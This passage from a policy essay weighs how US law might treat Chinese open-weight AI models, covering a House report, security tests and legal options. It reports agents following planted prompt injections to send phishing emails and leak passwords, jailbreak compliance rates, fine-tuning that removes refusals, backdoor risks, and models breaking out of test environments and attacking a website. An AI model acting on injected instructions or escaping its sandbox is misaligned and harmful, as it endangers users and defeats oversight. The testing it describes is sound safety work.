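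The standard contract clause limits the duty by defining a reasonable inquiry as a search for information the company already has, without an audit. This spares small contractors from investigating every model, but it also means that a company with detailed records has more to report than one that never asked where its models came from. Requiring suppliers to name each model's parent, or to say that they do not know it, would remove some of the advantage of not asking.

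### The House report

The two House committees want the government to go further. Their Republican chairs published a report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation of how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The chairs compare these models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which small carriers kept buying after official warnings because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it.

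The chairs argue that models will be harder to remove, because people can adapt them, rename them, and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading hub over the preceding year. Longpre and colleagues put the Chinese share at 17.1% for models created in the year to August 2025. Adoption may have risen quickly, or the two counts may differ in how they include converted copies.

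Airbnb, one of the committees' three case studies, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, while another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb has since told Reuters that most of its AI activity uses American models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

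DoorDash, the food-delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and running expenses. It estimated that replacing one, which was part of a larger system, could take six months, but it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so nobody could have learned of their use from purchase records.

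The third company was Anysphere, which built Cursor's Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. It told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

Yeni Şafak notes that the committees did not establish that Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or data leak at any of the three companies. DoorDash had also taken precautions that developers often skip. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) quotes the company as saying it checked model files against cryptographic hashes, allowed only secure file formats and treated the models' outputs as untrusted.

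When the report appeared, Congress had enacted none of its 12 recommendations. The chairs would ban Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process. They would also ban these models from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure and stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them. A standard for recording a model's origin and an AI bill of materials would help buyers identify what they were running.

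The chairs pair these restrictions with a national programme for American open-weight models. Developers would get public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to the best American models for use in training. Federal agencies would be early buyers of the resulting models. The committees found that the top American open-weight model ranked tenth in the latest independent ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese ones, so a ban without such a programme would leave many companies with a worse or more expensive option.

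### Data sent abroad and models run locally

Much of the argument for a ban concerns what people type into Chinese services. War on the Rocks points out that Chinese developers must cooperate with their country's intelligence agencies, and that users share proprietary code, business plans and sensitive messages with AI models. This is a strong reason not to use a service hosted in China, but when a company runs downloaded weights on its own servers, the developer does not receive the prompts. The China specialist Samm Sacks argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that what matters is who owns and operates the server.

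The House committees accept that running models in the United States greatly reduces this risk. Some risk remains because a repository's custom code could send data elsewhere, and a backdoored agent with internet access could be triggered to do the same. A company can prevent most of this by reading the code and blocking unnecessary outgoing connections, which are sensible precautions for American models too.

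The chairs also worry about dependence. Companies can keep using a model they have downloaded, but they may not get the next one. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights. China's commerce ministry has drafted rules that could restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" models. Both developments support the case for an American alternative, though DoorDash's estimates suggest that most companies could switch models much faster than a rural carrier could replace its radio masts.

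Some of the harms in the House report have little to do with which models American companies use. Attackers breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Keeping DeepSeek out of American companies would not stop criminals from downloading it.

### Tests of Chinese models

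Tests of the weights themselves are more relevant to a company that runs a model locally. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so the results do not depend on DeepSeek's online service.

In one experiment, CAISI gave AI agents simulated office tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents read. Agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or gave away passwords in the simulation. In another experiment, when CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

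A company should know about these large differences before giving the model access to its email. They are evidence of weak defences rather than sabotage, since an attacker would have to supply the malicious instructions. They apply to particular versions from 2025, and later models from DeepSeek or other Chinese companies may do better or worse.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested whether politically sensitive details in prompts made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. It gave the model 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in the surrounding details, and repeated each prompt five times. Without politically sensitive details, 19% of the programs had security flaws. When CrowdStrike told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%.

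Each variation produced only 250 programs, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow official Chinese positions might have unintentionally affected its code, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted the behaviour. Whatever the cause, a buyer could avoid the flaws by checking the code that the model writes.

More recent tests have focused on what attackers can do with the models. According to the House report, the US standards institute NIST found that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, was the most capable open-weight model yet at cyberattacks. Further training that cost about $4,400 cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the report. Anyone with the weights of an American open model could try the same kind of training.

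Unruly behaviour in tests is not specific to Chinese models. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute but did not try to break into other companies' websites. OpenAI's agents had gone further when they escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

### What a model's origin reveals

Uren finds the House report vague about the specific risks to companies, and notes that any AI system can have flaws that ordinary tests miss. Origin is a poor guide to whether a particular file is safe. The malicious repositories that used the names Qwen2 and Privacy Filter did not come from Alibaba or OpenAI, so a rule that blocked Chinese developers could have stopped the real Qwen2 while letting through the fake version of OpenAI's model. An outsider could also poison the public data that an American laboratory trains on.

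The best argument for considering origin is that if no scanner can rule out a backdoor, a buyer has to consider who might have had a reason to plant one and whether a government could force them to. A water company or a defence contractor could reasonably avoid a supplier that answers to a hostile state without waiting for proof of tampering. The argument is much weaker for a restaurant's menu translator, where a hidden fault could do little damage.

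A ban by origin also becomes harder to apply as people modify and combine models. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. A backdoor can survive fine-tuning, so the start-up's changes would not necessarily make the model safe. But a rule that disqualified any model with even one distant Chinese ancestor would exclude a large part of the hub and depend on records of models' ancestry that are often missing.

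A general ban on private use could also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban Chinese AI Models* describes a letter from 179 AI companies, later joined by OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon, that urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Many of these companies have a financial interest in cheap models, and their support does not settle whether the models are secure.

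### Comparing the legal options

Lawmakers could combine several of the following measures.

| Option | Who bears the duty | What others can verify | Effect on unpaid publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the model behind a product | The company that sells or runs the product | Sometimes the parent model, through a descent test | Small, though buyers may ask them for records |
| Liability for those who deploy | The company that sells or runs the product | The harm, and which checks the company made | No direct duty, but cautious companies may avoid unknown names |
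| Duties on hubs | The hub | Whether it scans files, labels them and acts on reports | More forms, and some false warnings |
| Procurement exclusion | Agencies and their contractors | Named products, but often not hidden descent | Those who build on an excluded model lose users |
| Public testing | A government body | The results, if it publishes its methods and each file's hash | None, but their models may go untested |
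| Publicly funded open models | Taxpayers | The data, code and weights, if the funder requires their release | Better-documented models to build on |

Disclosure is the lightest of these measures. The Trump administration has considered making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, to discourage their use without banning them, three people told Reuters in November 2026. Requiring companies to disclose every model they use, including its exact version, would improve security more, because customers could then look up faults in American and European models too. A company could lie or be misled about its models, but customers could at least hold it accountable for a false statement.

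Liability puts the cost of harm on the party best placed to reduce it. The company that deploys a model decides whether the model can send payments or only draft replies, and it can test the exact file it uses. But even a careful company cannot detect every backdoor. If courts held the company responsible for faults that nobody could have found, it might buy insurance or use only models from large companies, and a careful volunteer who shares models would lose users without having broken any rule.

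Duties on hubs would reach many small publishers through a few organisations. Legislators could require hubs to scan files, provide a field for the parent model and offer a way to appeal against warnings, and inspectors could check all three. But nobody can guarantee that millions of uploaded models are safe. If the law required hubs to do so, their easiest response would be to stop accepting files from strangers.

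Procurement exclusion works best when the product is easy to identify. An agency can reliably block DeepSeek's app, but its contractors will struggle to find every model derived from DeepSeek's. Limiting the exclusion to sensitive systems would let contractors spend more effort on each system. It would also reduce the pressure on volunteers to prove the origin of every model theirs are built on.

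Public testing would help buyers who cannot afford to run their own tests, but governments have been slow to provide it. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months. The article cites a joint US and UK assessment of Kimi K3 as evidence that governments can move faster. Testers would still have to choose among millions of models, and a result for a laboratory's original weights would not cover the quantised copy that many people run.

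Publicly funded models would address the lack of alternatives, but their value for security would depend on the terms of the funding. If the government paid only for downloadable weights, users would have to trust an American developer's account of its training instead of a Chinese developer's. The government could also require developers to publish their training data, code, signed hashes and conversion records, so that outsiders could investigate a suspected fault from the finished file back to its sources.
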